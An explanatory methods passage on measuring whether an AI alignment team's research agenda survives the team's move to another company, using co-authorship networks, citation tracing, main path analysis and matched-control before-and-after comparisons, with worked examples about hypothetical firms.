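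Suppose the team at Alder had six members, and four of them move to Birch and keep publishing together. That is 67 percent of the people, but six people form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and the four who moved form only 6 of them, or 40 percent. The two who stayed form one more pair, and the other eight pairs now have one member at each company. If half the team had moved, only 3 of the 15 pairs, or 20 percent, would have gone with them. The percentage of people who moved therefore overstates how much of the collaboration moved, especially when the team splits near the middle.

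The figure is more useful if it counts only pairs who had written together before the departure. If ten of the 15 pairs had done so, and five of those ten are now at Birch, then half of the existing collaborations moved. Excluding papers left over from Alder also helps, because one paper signed by all four would make all six pairs look intact.

There is little evidence about how many collaborations a move normally ends. Petersen (2018), in *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility*, compared physicists' papers from the five years before and after they moved to another country. According to Petersen, researchers stopped collaborating with everyone in the old country after 11 percent of these moves, and 34 percent of moves were to a country where they had no earlier collaborators. This reading assumes that the paper swapped the definitions of the two figures by mistake, as it seems to have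 done. If the printed definitions are correct, researchers stopped collaborating with everyone in the old country after 34 percent of moves.

On either reading, most movers kept some tie. But the sample included only researchers with at least three papers both before and after the move, so it leaves out anyone who stopped publishing. Also, unlike physicists who emigrate, employees of competing AI companies may not be free to keep writing with old colleagues.

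### People who connect groups

*Betweenness centrality* measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors linking two other people. Suppose that three researchers at Alder have all written with one another, and so have three at Birch. Ines, who moved from Alder to Birch, has written with all six, and there are no other links. Each of the nine possible pairs of one Alder researcher and one Birch researcher is connected through Ines, so her betweenness is nine and everybody else's is zero. (Where two equally short chains link a pair, each gets half the credit.)

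High betweenness is a good way to spot people who have moved or work in two places. It does not show that they did most of the work, because Ines would score nine even if she had written only one paper with each group.

The 200-paper study, which covered 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, found this pattern across AI safety. Fewer than 10 percent of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60 percent of the top quarter for betweenness. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career. Their large share of the top quarter is partly a result of the measure itself, since publishing with two groups raises the score.

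The study also described the big laboratories as insular. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers in the study, but they ranked well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is higher for institutions with ties to other well-connected institutions. When a team leaves an insular laboratory, few outsiders will have worked with it, so its former and new colleagues are the main people who could continue the agenda. A later paper with authors from both the team's old and new employers would also stand out.

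A commenter on the study objected that the universities' central position might be an artifact. Fellowship programs such as MATS, which had contributed to about 185 papers, use mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that fellows might list their graduate school as their affiliation, which would credit a university with work done close to industry. They promised to check how common this was.

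The students chose their 200 papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the canon. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a wider and more systematic corpus of 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In that corpus, 83 percent of co-authorship ties linked two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

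Before building the author network, Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 people, or 22 percent. They said the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyze, and their measures would partly reflect how many one-paper authors each camp had. The filter is reasonable for mapping two fields, but in a study of a team that moves to another organization, it would remove junior members, recent hires and most of the newcomers at the destination. Newcomers are important evidence because an agenda that attracts them no longer depends only on the people who brought it.

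### Who did the work

Author order means different things in different fields. In computer science the first author usually leads the work and the last is often the senior adviser, while economists commonly list authors alphabetically. Some AI papers also use alphabetical order, and an analyst who doesn't notice will mistakenly credit the agenda to people whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

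Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, inferred who wrote which part of a paper from its source files. Most papers on arXiv are written in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which authors can define shortcuts called macros. Researchers reuse their macros for years, so a macro found in one author's earlier papers suggests that this author wrote the passage where it appears. In one paper with two authors, they traced 40 macros to one and eight to the other, and so credited them with five-sixths and one-sixth of the writing.

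Yang and colleagues analyzed 730,914 papers and found that first authors wrote more of the technical sections, such as methods and results, while last authors wrote more of the introduction and discussion. If alignment teams work the same way, a first author who leaves takes technical know-how, while a last author who leaves takes an understanding of why the team pursued the problem and perhaps the plan for the next study.

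The method provides evidence of who wrote a paper, but not proof. Where authors had described their own contributions, 88 percent of the people it identified as writers had reported writing, but it identified only 69 percent of those who had. It may miss junior authors, who have few earlier papers to match, and macros copied between co-authors may cause errors. Yang and colleagues also compared their estimates with editing logs, but they had logs for only two papers, and the match was moderate.

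Lulin Yang and colleagues' own author list shows how simple rules for assigning credit go wrong. Yang is listed first, Jiaxin Pei second and Lingfei Wu last. Footnotes mark Yang and Pei as equal contributors and co-first authors, and Pei and Wu as corresponding authors. Counting only the first name credits Yang, and counting only the last name credits Wu. Neither rule credits Pei, who is both a co-first author and a corresponding author. Equal-contribution marks are common in AI research, so an analyst should record everyone who has one as a first author.

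*Contribution statements*, which list what each author did, are more direct. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) collected 89,575 of them from four journals and grouped the activities that the same people tended to perform. One group was leadership: conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. The other activities were support, such as collecting data, running analyses or commenting on drafts. They calculated each paper's *L-ratio*, the share of its authors who had a leading role. A paper by six people, two of whom led, has an L-ratio of 2/6, or 0.33.

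Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to guess from other signs who led the work. Leading authors were more likely to be first or corresponding author, to have introduced the references that the paper cites, and to have worked on its topics before. When the model labeled somebody a leader, it was right 79 percent of the time, and it found 79 percent of the leaders. Xu and colleagues applied it to 16.4 million papers. It is accurate enough for comparing thousands of teams, but it would probably misclassify somebody on a team of six. They trained it on papers from journals that publish mostly natural science and medicine, so its accuracy on AI preprints is unknown.

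Even contribution statements can be interpreted in more than one way. Xu and colleagues reported an average L-ratio of 0.43 in PLOS ONE and 0.45 in PNAS, so on average fewer than half of a paper's authors led. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, counted the same seven activities as leading in 150,817 papers from PLOS journals and PNAS. Outside China, Japan and South Korea, about half of these papers had an L-ratio above 0.75. These results are hard to reconcile, and the most likely explanation is that the two groups' programs parsed the statements differently. An analyst with thirty papers should read the statements rather than use a program.

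Authors write contribution statements about themselves and one another, so the statements may not reveal *honorary authorship*, which means listing someone who did little or nothing, often the head of the laboratory. Honorary authorship can make an agenda seem to follow a well-known leader to a new employer when the people who did the work stayed behind. An analyst can look for papers on the agenda that the leader wrote with a small group, or for talks in which the leader explains technical details. If the analyst finds neither, that is a reason to give the leader's move less weight.

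Team bylines don't name individual contributors. OpenAI published its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 under the company's name and listed contributors by area of work at the end. A database that reads only the author line will record OpenAI as the sole author. If a team mostly published this way before leaving an organization and its members used their own names afterward, their personal output would appear to jump. The contributor list is worth copying into the corpus by hand, along with each person's area of work.

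### Removing one person

When a team's papers keep appearing at a new employer, one very productive person may be writing nearly all of them. To test this, the analyst removes that person from the data and checks whether the line of research still appears.

Suppose the four people who moved from Alder to Birch are Ines, Joel, Kavya and Liam. In the two years after the move, allowing for publication lag, Birch publishes six papers on the old agenda. The contribution statements show who led each one.

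| Paper, in order of date | Authors | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines, Joel, Kavya | Ines |
| 2 | Ines, Liam | Ines |
| 3 | Ines, Joel, a new hire | Joel |
| 4 | Ines, Joel, Kavya, Liam | Ines and Kavya |
| 5 | Ines, two new hires | One of the new hires |
| 6 | Joel, Kavya | Joel |

The earlier measures suggest that the collaboration moved intact, because all four movers are still active and all six of their pairs still publish together. But Ines is an author of five of the six papers. Removing her papers leaves one, which includes Joel and Kavya but not Liam. Removing Joel's papers instead leaves two, Kavya's three and Liam's four.

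This strict version assumes that nothing Ines signed would exist without her. A looser version removes only the papers she led, alone or jointly, which leaves the third, fifth and sixth. A report can reasonably give both results, with one of the six papers remaining under the strict version and three under the looser one. The dates also suggest that the agenda is spreading to other people at Birch, since Ines led or jointly led three of the first four papers and neither of the last two. The reverse order would suggest that the others were moving away from it.

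The strict version almost certainly overstates how much a group depends on one person, because the others would have done some work without them. Azoulay and colleagues studied actual removals, the deaths of scientists, and found that their former co-authors' output fell by only about a fifth. Studies of hired inventors address a related question, using matched controls to estimate how much of a new employer's use of old ideas comes from the recruit personally.

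The test also needs a baseline, because any group loses a lot when its most connected member leaves. Roytburg and Miller ran a similar test on their whole network. At the start, 88 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers ran through the top 5 percent of authors. After Roytburg and Miller deleted the 200 best-connected authors, this fell to 51 percent, and they concluded that the links between the fields were fragile. But they also ran the deletion on randomized networks, in which each author had the same number of ties but to different people, and the figure fell from 77 to 18 percent. The real network withstood the loss better by this measure, so the drop is weak evidence of unusual fragility.

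For a single team, the best baseline is its own past. If removing Ines from the six seed papers at Alder also leaves only one, the agenda always depended on her. If it leaves four, the agenda was a shared project at Alder and has come to depend on her since the move. Comparing the team with a few of similar size that did not break up would show whether either result is unusual. The analyst should also confirm that Ines wrote every paper credited to her, since a profile that combines several people's papers would make the agenda look more dependent on her than it is.

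The analyst should run the same test on the original organization. Two of the six members stayed at Alder. Suppose the company has since published three more papers on mistake-finding, and both of them signed all three. If one led every paper and the other only commented on drafts, Alder's continued work on the agenda depends on a single employee, who could leave too.

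## Citations: which later papers built on the agenda

Author lists show where a team's members went, but not whether anyone still uses their findings. Ines might lead six papers at Birch that don't use the team's old results, while someone at Cedar who has never met her builds a whole project on them. Reference lists help distinguish these cases, because a paper that uses earlier results normally cites them.

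Citations can also reveal an agenda that has been renamed, since researchers will probably still cite the papers that began it. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, described a citation as "immune to change in terminology". Hummon and Doreian (1989) quote this in *Connectivity in a Citation Network*, but also warn that authors cite themselves, cite work they reject, and cite for show or flattery.

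### Tracing citations forward

*Forward citation tracing* collects the later papers that cite the seed papers. The analyst looks up every version of each seed paper, because a database may list citations to the preprint and the conference version separately. A paper that cites several seed papers counts once. The analyst then sorts the citing papers by whether their authors work at the origin organization, the destination organization or elsewhere.

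A *self-citation* is a citation by a paper that shares an author with the paper it cites. Studies of scientific influence often discard self-citations, but here they are part of the evidence and need a separate count. Suppose that 60 papers cite at least one of the Alder team's six seed papers in the two years after the departure:

| Citing papers from | Total | Share an author with a seed paper they cite | Share no author |
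|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (origin) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Birch (destination) | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Outsiders | 38 | 2 | 36 |

Discarding self-citations would leave Birch with three papers and suggest the agenda had hardly reached it. Counting all 12 would hide that nine come from the people who wrote the seed papers, who may be building on them or just citing them out of habit. The other three Birch papers are better evidence that the agenda has spread beyond the people who brought it. The outsiders' 36 papers could be anything from replications to passing mentions, and someone has to read them to find out.

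People also cite their acquaintances, which affects any count taken after a team splits up. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, matched citations in 1,746 papers from 2025 language-processing conferences to a network of co-authors. Where they could place both the citing and cited authors in the network, 7 to 10 percent of citations went to the citing authors' own work or to a direct co-author's. The rate was higher for citations that supported a claim than for those that contrasted with one. The true rate may differ, because they could place only about a quarter of all citations and looked only at first and last authors. For several years after a split, nearly everyone on each side will be a former co-author of someone on the other, so citations between Alder and Birch are weaker evidence of influence than citations from Cedar.

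### Shared references and shared readers

*Bibliographic coupling*, which Kessler proposed in 1963, compares the reference lists of two papers. The analyst divides the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. If a seed paper has 40 references, a later paper has 90, and 12 appear in both, the coupling is 12 / √(40 × 90) = 12 / 60 = 0.2. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

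Whether a coupling of 0.2 is high depends on the field, so the analyst needs to compare it with the average coupling among the seed papers and the average between the seed papers and work by unrelated teams from the same year. If these averages are 0.25 and 0.03, the later paper appears to belong to the agenda.

Shared references to famous papers inflate the score. If almost everyone in the field cites eight of the 12 shared references, removing those eight from both lists lowers the score to 4 / √(32 × 82), or about 0.08. A gentler correction weights each shared reference by 1/ln(d), where d is the number of papers linked to it by citation. A reference with 20 links then counts 0.33, and one with 10,000 counts 0.11.

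Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, compared that weighting with many other methods for predicting which works a researcher's next paper would cite. They found that a researcher's own past papers predicted this better than the past papers of other people working on similar topics. Coupling therefore partly reflects who wrote the papers. If Ines's papers at Birch share many references with her papers at Alder, this may only mean she still reads the same things. Papers at Birch that none of the movers wrote are a cleaner test.

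*Co-citation*, which Small introduced in 1973, links two papers when a later paper cites both. If 25 papers cite a seed paper, 16 cite a Birch paper and 10 cite both, the same formula gives 10 / √(25 × 16) = 0.5. Unlike coupling, which is fixed once both papers are published, co-citation can rise or fall as new papers appear. A high value means that later researchers treat Birch's work and Alder's as one line of research. Co-citations take years to accumulate, so the measure is of little use soon after a departure.

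### Main path analysis

Forward tracing finds papers that cite the seed papers directly. Over several years, an agenda may pass through a chain of papers, the last of which cites only the one before it. Main path analysis, which Hummon and Doreian introduced, traces the most heavily used route through a whole citation network.

In an example network of six papers, A to F, each link runs from the cited paper to the one that cites it, following the flow of ideas. The links are A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and B–F. A and B cite nothing in the network, and no paper in it cites E or F. Five paths run from beginning to end: A–C–D–E, A–C–D–F, B–C–D–E, B–C–D–F and B–F.

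Hummon and Doreian proposed three ways to weight the links. Batagelj later introduced another, the *search path count*, in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*. It is the simplest to do by hand. It counts the paths that use each link, and the analyst can calculate it without listing them by multiplying the number of ways to reach the start of the link by the number of ways to go on from its end.

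| Link | Ways to reach its start | Ways to go on from its end | Paths using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B–C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C–D | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D–E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D–F | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B–F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To find the main path, the analyst starts at A or B and always follows the link with the highest count. Both routes go through C and then D, where the links to E and F have equal counts. Link C–D lies on four of the five paths, so it marks the lineage.

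Suppose that A, B and C are Alder papers from before the departure, D and E are Birch papers, and F is a Cedar paper. The agenda then crossed from Alder to Birch at the link C–D, and most of the connection between Cedar's paper and the original work runs through Birch. But the count treats every citation alike, so if D cites C only in a list of background reading, the apparent lineage isn't real. A main path is usually short enough that an analyst can check every link by reading the passage where the citation appears.

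Hummon and Doreian tried the method on 40 milestones in the discovery of DNA's role and structure, which earlier researchers had taken from a history by Isaac Asimov. The main path had ten steps, from Miescher's 1871 paper on nucleic acid through Watson and Crick in 1953 to work published in 1961 and 1962. It included all seven events that the earlier researchers had scored as best connected.

This was an easy test because a historian had already removed everything unimportant, but the results still had gaps. Mendel's experiments on heredity had no citation link to the main stream. Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick for X-ray work on DNA, fell just off the main path. Hummon and Doreian suggest that breakthroughs in method may often fall just off the path too. An alignment team that mostly built tools or datasets for others could therefore look marginal, even if later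 work depended on it.

Preprints can create loops in a citation network because authors can revise them. If paper X appears in January, paper Y cites it in April, and a June revision of X cites Y, the two papers form a loop and the number of citation paths becomes infinite. Batagelj found large loops of this kind in a network of arXiv physics papers that treated all versions of a paper as one. Remedies include merging the papers in a loop, deleting a link, and splitting each paper into a preprint and a final version, with citations within the loop directed to the preprints. For a small alignment corpus, the simplest remedy is to use only the references in each paper's first version.

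### Ready-made clusters

Some organizations have already grouped the scientific literature by citation. ETO's *Research Cluster Dataset* sorts articles from a collection of over 287 million into nearly 92,000 clusters. Since December 2025, ETO has combined citation links with the similarity of titles and abstracts. An algorithm then groups articles that are much more connected to one another than to the rest.

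The algorithm involves some randomness, so ETO ran it five times and dropped any citation link whose two papers landed in the same cluster fewer than three times. ETO also dissolves clusters of fewer than 50 articles and moves their articles to other clusters. With these steps, fewer than 1 percent of articles change clusters from one run to the next.

CSET, the Georgetown center whose data team builds the clusters, used an earlier version of them to study AI safety. It looked for clusters on robustness (preventing failures in unusual conditions), interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn what its objective should be), then examined how they had grown, which countries were active in them and which publications had been influential. The clusters suit topics this broad because they generally hold hundreds of articles. A team's agenda may amount to a few dozen and fall below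 the minimum cluster size.

ETO warns that some clusters have no single clear topic and that the dataset is unsuitable for some analyses. It adds new articles roughly monthly but does not regularly create or delete clusters. An article that appears between full updates joins the cluster it cites most and may switch later.

These rules bias the clusters toward continuity. ETO last drew the boundaries in 2025, using only articles more than 1,000 days old, so papers published after about the end of 2022 did not affect them. If a team left in 2024 and began something new, its papers went into whichever old cluster they cited most, and would seem to continue it. Analysts also can't safely compare clusters from before and after the change of method in December 2025. They can still use the clusters to find outside papers that forward tracing missed, and to check whether the surrounding area was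 growing or shrinking.

### Why authors cite a paper

A citation that extends the seed paper's method is much stronger evidence that an agenda continued than one in a list of background reading, so researchers usually classify citations by purpose. *SemanticCite* (2025) uses six categories, including "extension", which marks work that builds directly on the cited paper. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt large AI models, sorts citations into background, uses and extends. It used language models to do this after older classifiers gave mixed results.

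*Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 openly available language models on two standard collections of labeled citations. After extra training, the best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100, of 87 on the collection with three categories (background, method and comparison of results) and 68 on the one with six. Specialized classifiers had reached 89 and 77. Models do worse on the six-category collection, which is the only one that separates "extends" from "uses", the distinction that matters most here.

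People do not agree with each other much better. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) had annotators label the purpose of 998 citations and reports an alpha of 0.596. *MasterSet* (2026) had annotators judge 510 citations in AI papers and reports alphas of 0.461 and 0.492 on two tasks. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a person picked the four most important citations in each paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose 1.72 of those four on average, though it found at least one of them 90 percent of the time.

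For the *Sci-Reasoning* dataset (2026), GPT-5 read 3,819 papers and chose five to ten key predecessors for each. An analyst can conveniently check whether the seed papers are among them, but should be careful with datasets like this because another reader, human or machine, might well choose different predecessors.

Annotators agreed more on a more factual question, whether a later paper used an earlier method as a comparison in its own experiments. *LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) recorded a link only in that case. Its annotators reached an alpha of 0.85, and a program that read the full papers scored an F1 of 93 against their labels. The team extracted 164,948 such links from papers at 17 AI conferences. These links are less useful for tracing an agenda than the accuracy suggests, because a new method may replace the one it is compared with rather than build on it. Popular baselines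 also joined large numbers of otherwise separate papers into huge networks, which the team had to split up by algorithm. The team left out surveys and benchmark papers, and the corpus has no preprints or blog posts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues had an AI model classify the citations in their 1,746 papers. It labeled 21 percent as supporting, 19 percent as contrasting and 60 percent as merely mentioning the cited work, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 73 percent of a 90-sentence sample. If the same shares held in the Alder example, about 22 of the 36 outsider papers would only mention the seed papers. Discarding the contrasting citations along with the mere mentions could remove the agenda's most direct successors, because the "contrasting" category includes citations of any baseline that the new paper improves on.

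Authors can also criticize so politely that a classifier misses it. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a 1975 footnote that credits one author with introducing a distinction and two others with having "reiterated" it. One of those two, G. Nigel Gilbert, later argued that the footnote could be an implied rebuke for failing to give credit. GPT-5 noticed the same wording, but over 90 attempts it more often read the footnote as tracing an idea's lineage. Changing the instructions or examples in the prompt also changed its interpretations. This is a single footnote, but mistaking criticism for lineage would overstate how much later papers built on an agenda.

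The opposite error, missing papers that did build on an agenda, may be larger. Pandey and colleagues asked researchers which earlier works had most directly inspired their published papers. Citing passages were available for 1,640 of the works they named, and a classifier found language about building on the work in only 7.6 percent of those cases. Two reviewers checked 40 of the cases the classifier had rejected and found no such language in any, so misclassification does not explain the low figure. Where complete reference lists existed, 10.6 percent of the named works were missing from them. Over half the surveyed papers were in the life sciences and only 4 percent in computer science and mathematics, so the figures for AI may be different. Still, if most researchers don't say which works they built on, the absence of phrases like "we build on" is weak evidence that an agenda was not continued.

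For a single team, the analyst can avoid most of this by reading the citing passages. Two people should label them separately, without seeing who wrote each paper. They can answer narrow questions, such as whether the new paper runs the seed paper's code, reuses its data, or tests a prediction it made. Asking a few authors what inspired them would reveal some influences that the text leaves out.

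### Famous papers, new papers and work outside the indexes

Some seed papers are cited by many papers outside the agenda being traced. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that set out a list of research problems, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, and most of them presumably do not continue any particular agenda of its authors. An analyst using such a seed paper can count only papers that also cite a second seed paper, or run the trace with and without the widely cited paper.

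A paper from last month has almost no citations, so a count taken today favors older work. Counting citations over the same length of time for every paper, such as the first 12 months after publication, corrects for this. Newer papers can't be compared this way yet, but bibliographic coupling works on them immediately because their reference lists are already complete.

Much alignment research appears in blog posts, which tend to cite one another through hyperlinks that an index built from formal reference lists will miss. An analyst can save the relevant sites, extract the links with a program, and count each link to a seed paper or an earlier post as a citation. These links are best counted separately from formal citations, because adding one takes a blogger very little effort.

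Citations don't capture internal use. Alder's engineers could use the team's mistake-finding method every day to train the company's models and never publish anything about it. A lack of citations from Alder can therefore mean that the company abandoned the agenda or that it adopted the method completely.

AI-written text may also be distorting citation data. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed citation sentences from papers and had six language models fill the gaps. The replacements were less often critical and tended to cite older work. At most 1.6 percent of their citations were to the papers' own authors or direct collaborators, compared with 7 to 10 percent in the originals. Researchers who draft with AI presumably add their own papers afterward. But if a team began leaving its related-work sections to a model at about the time it moved, its self-citations could fall even though its research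 had not changed.

Such difficulties have led some researchers to prefer co-authorship for this field. In the comments on *What holds AI safety together?*, a reader suggested adding a citation analysis, which would cover a far larger population than 200 chosen papers. The students who built the co-authorship network replied that they had seriously considered one but could not find a convincing way to adjust for time in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints. They also thought citations were much more ambiguous than publicly acknowledged co-authorship, and they were studying collaboration rather than influence.

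The students' objections matter less in a study of one team, where an analyst can read every citing passage and compare papers of the same age. Co-authorship data also cannot show that outsiders have taken up an agenda. Cedar's researchers never wrote a paper with anyone from Alder, so a co-authorship network would not link them to the team whose method they use.

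## Before-and-after comparisons with matched controls

Suppose 16 papers from Alder cited the mistake-finding team's six seed papers in the two years before the team left, and 10 did in the two years after. Alder may have lost interest in the work, but the drop could also have occurred because papers usually draw fewer citations as they age, because Alder published less overall, or because the database missed some of its recent papers. A rise would be just as hard to interpret, because a growing field produces more citations to almost everything in it.

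A comparison group helps to separate the departure from these other causes. Imagine a company called Elm, where a team published six papers on a related problem at about the same time as the Alder team, and nobody left. Over the same two periods, the number of Elm papers citing that work fell from 15 to 11. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the comparison group's change from the change in the group that interests the analyst:

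(10 − 16) − (11 − 15) = −6 − (−4) = −2

Alder's count fell by six papers and Elm's fell by four, so the departure might explain two of Alder's lost papers. This calculation assumes that, without the departure, Alder's count would have changed by the same amount as Elm's, even if the two counts started at different levels. The assumption is untestable because nobody can observe what Alder would have published if the team had stayed, but the analyst can check whether the two counts moved together before the departure.

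Large studies apply the same subtraction to thousands of pairs. For each paper or patent by someone who moved, researchers find a *matched control*, a similar one whose author did not move.

### Scientists who changed universities

Azoulay and colleagues (2012) used this design to compare elite life scientists who had changed universities with those who had stayed. They asked whether the places a scientist left and joined cited the scientist's work differently after the move.

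They concentrated on articles and patents that predated the move. A new laboratory can change the quality of a scientist's later work, so a change in citations to papers already in print is easier to attribute to the move itself.

Each control article had to come from the same journal and year as the mover's article, with a similar number of authors and with the scientist in the same position on the author list. Among the qualifying articles, the researchers chose the one whose yearly citations up to the move were closest to those of the mover's article. In one pair, both articles appeared in *Cell* in 1981, and by 1985 one had 73 citations and the other 67. Masayasu Nomura, the senior scientist on one of them, moved from Wisconsin to California in 1986.

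Strict matching produces good comparisons, but it excludes many articles and leaves an unusual subset of the work. The researchers found controls for only 10,249 of the movers' 40,023 articles, about a quarter. Dropping the same-journal rule would have raised the share to 70 percent, and requiring the scientists themselves to be similar would have cut it below 10 percent.

The results are the average change in yearly citations to each article or patent after the move, compared with its control:

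| Type of citation | From the origin area | From the destination area |
|---|---|---|
| Articles citing the scientist's earlier articles | +0.026, too small to distinguish from zero | +0.069 |
| Patents citing the scientist's earlier articles | −0.026 | +0.007, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Patents citing the scientist's earlier patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

Scientists near the old university went on citing their former neighbor's articles at about the same rate. Patent holders there, mostly companies, cited the scientist's patents less. At the destination, article citations rose by an amount equal to one extra citation per article every 14 or 15 years. (The chapter's text describes the fall in patents citing articles at the origin as a quarter of a citation a year, about ten times the figure in its own table.)

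The effect at the destination was larger when the mover was first or last author (0.077) than when the mover was a middle author (0.047), as expected if people mainly bring the work they led.

Two details weaken the case that the moves caused these changes. At the destination, article citations began rising two years before the scientist arrived. The year before the move, movers' articles had already received 0.62 citations each from the destination, compared with 0.36 for the controls. (The controls didn't move, so the researchers assigned each of them a random location from the list of places that movers went to.) Institutions seem to recruit people whose ideas they already use. At the origin, the decline in patent citations may have started almost four years before the scientist left, although that early decline was small and uncertain.

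Article citations at the origin held steady, but the old colleagues may have kept citing papers that no longer influenced them. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that scientists sometimes cite well-known work out of ceremony.

Jaffe (2012), the economist who discussed the study at the conference where it first appeared, was largely complimentary. His *Comment on "The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space"* called the design "about as clean a causal test as you can get." But he wanted to see the raw citation counts before the subtraction, because the same difference could come from a lasting rise at the new location or from a quick burst that fades. He thought readers should know what had happened before asking what caused it. He also pointed out that the main test covers only work done before the move, not the scientist's new research. He was unconvinced by the study's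 speculation that scientists move too little for the good of science.

The published chapter includes a short analysis of articles that scientists wrote after moving. These drew slightly fewer citations from the old location and slightly more from the new one than similar articles by scientists who stayed. The chapter cautions against reading much into this, because scientists may move when their old colleagues have lost interest in the direction of their work.

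### Inventors who changed companies

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, studied firms that hire inventors from other firms, a setting closer to AI companies. Over 12 years, they followed 3,976 patents, each by a single inventor who later changed employer. Each control patent came from another firm, had the same technology class and application year, and was by an inventor who did not change employer. The outcome was how many times a year the hiring firm cited each patent.

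| Yearly citations per patent from the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |
| Difference | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | +0.0246 |

The numbers are small because they count citations from one firm to one patent in one year. A hiring firm cited a given patent about once every 71 years before the move and about once every 25 years afterward.

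The raw rise of 0.0256 citations a year is 183 percent of the starting rate of 0.0140. Subtracting the controls' change leaves 0.0246, or 176 percent. The study's headline estimate is higher, at 0.0283, or about 202 percent, because it comes from a regression that compares each patent with its own earlier record and adjusts for the patent's age and the calendar year. The simple averages pool all the patents, so inventors who moved early contribute more "after" years than those who moved late, and the regression accounts for this. The abstract of the journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), gives about 219 percent.

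The controls made little difference here because citations to them barely changed. The data from before the move mattered more, because hiring firms were already citing their future recruits' patents more than twice as often as they cited the controls. An analyst who compared the two groups only after the move would therefore have attributed 0.0335 citations a year to the move.

Citations to the recruits' patents also rose slightly in the two years before the move, which suggested that the controls were not similar enough. Singh and Agrawal therefore built a stricter sample that also matched on earlier citations and the inventor's patenting history. They found controls for 2,543 of the patents, and the early rise disappeared. The estimated boost hardly changed, at 0.0296 citations a year, but patents in this sample started from a rate of only 0.0022, so the increase was more than 1,300 percent.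 When the starting rate is this low, the percentage mostly reflects that rate, so the absolute change is safer to report.

The stricter sample also shows who was doing the citing:

- Recruits citing their own earlier patents accounted for 46 percent of the boost.
- Past collaborators of the recruit accounted for about 22 percent.
- Everyone else at the hiring firm accounted for 32 percent.

This is the remove-one-person test with a control group added. When the recruit's own citations are excluded, a little over half of the boost remains. The recruit's share fell slowly, and for at least eight years after the move, recruits accounted for more than a third of the hiring firm's citations to their old patents. A firm that hires someone for their ideas may therefore depend on that person for a long time.

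Singh and Agrawal say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas, and avoid saying that hiring causes it. Firms choose whom to hire, and if a company recruits an inventor just as it decides to enter a new area, its citations to the inventor's patents would rise even if the inventor contributed nothing. The move dates are also estimates, roughly the midpoint between an inventor's last patent at the old firm and first patent at the new one. The researchers dropped moves where that gap was longer than four years.

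### What carries over to alignment teams

Neither study examines a case very similar to the departure of an alignment team. Both follow individuals, and when a whole team leaves, fewer people remain to continue its work. The study of life scientists covers only moves between distant academic institutions. The study of inventors follows people between companies, but through patents they applied for alone in the 1980s. Alignment researchers mostly publish papers and posts, usually with co-authors.

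Both studies also mainly measure the use of old results, so counts of new work on the agenda need their own comparison.

The effect of a move may also be too small to detect for a single team. If a move adds 0.069 citations per article per year, as it did for the life scientists, six seed papers would gain less than one citation in two years. Azoulay and colleagues could detect a change that small because they had 10,249 pairs. AI papers may attract citations faster, but a single team's counts will also vary more from year to year for reasons unrelated to any departure.

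Suitable controls are also scarce. The life-science study excluded controls by anyone who had collaborated with a mover, since the move might affect them. In alignment, where a few companies employ many of the researchers, that rule could exclude most of the teams worth comparing.

Some of the practice transfers. An analyst can match controls on citation history and plot several years before the departure to see whether the change had already begun. Printing the raw counts next to the difference, as Jaffe does, is also sensible.

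### Designs for a handful of departures

Standard statistical tests can be unreliable when only a few cases have experienced the event. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated data in which the event had no effect and compared a few affected cases with 100 controls. A standard test designed to have a 5 percent false-positive rate had a rate of 84 percent with one affected case and 15 percent with five. The simulated conditions were fairly favorable, so the test could perform worse on real data.

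This happens because the test estimates how much affected cases normally vary from the differences among them. With only one case, that estimate is zero, so any gap counts as a real effect. Adding controls does not solve this, because the test needs more affected cases. Six seed papers from one team still count as one case, because a single departure affected all of them.

According to Alvarez and colleagues, methods for a single affected case have to rely on either many controls or many earlier periods. The first approach assumes that the controls' random variation resembles that of the affected case, and the second that the affected case would have kept varying as it did before. Alignment agendas tend to have few controls and few earlier periods to draw on.

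In a placebo-date test, the analyst repeats the calculation using earlier dates when no such departure occurred. If these false dates produce changes as large as the real one, the real change is weak evidence that the departure had an effect.

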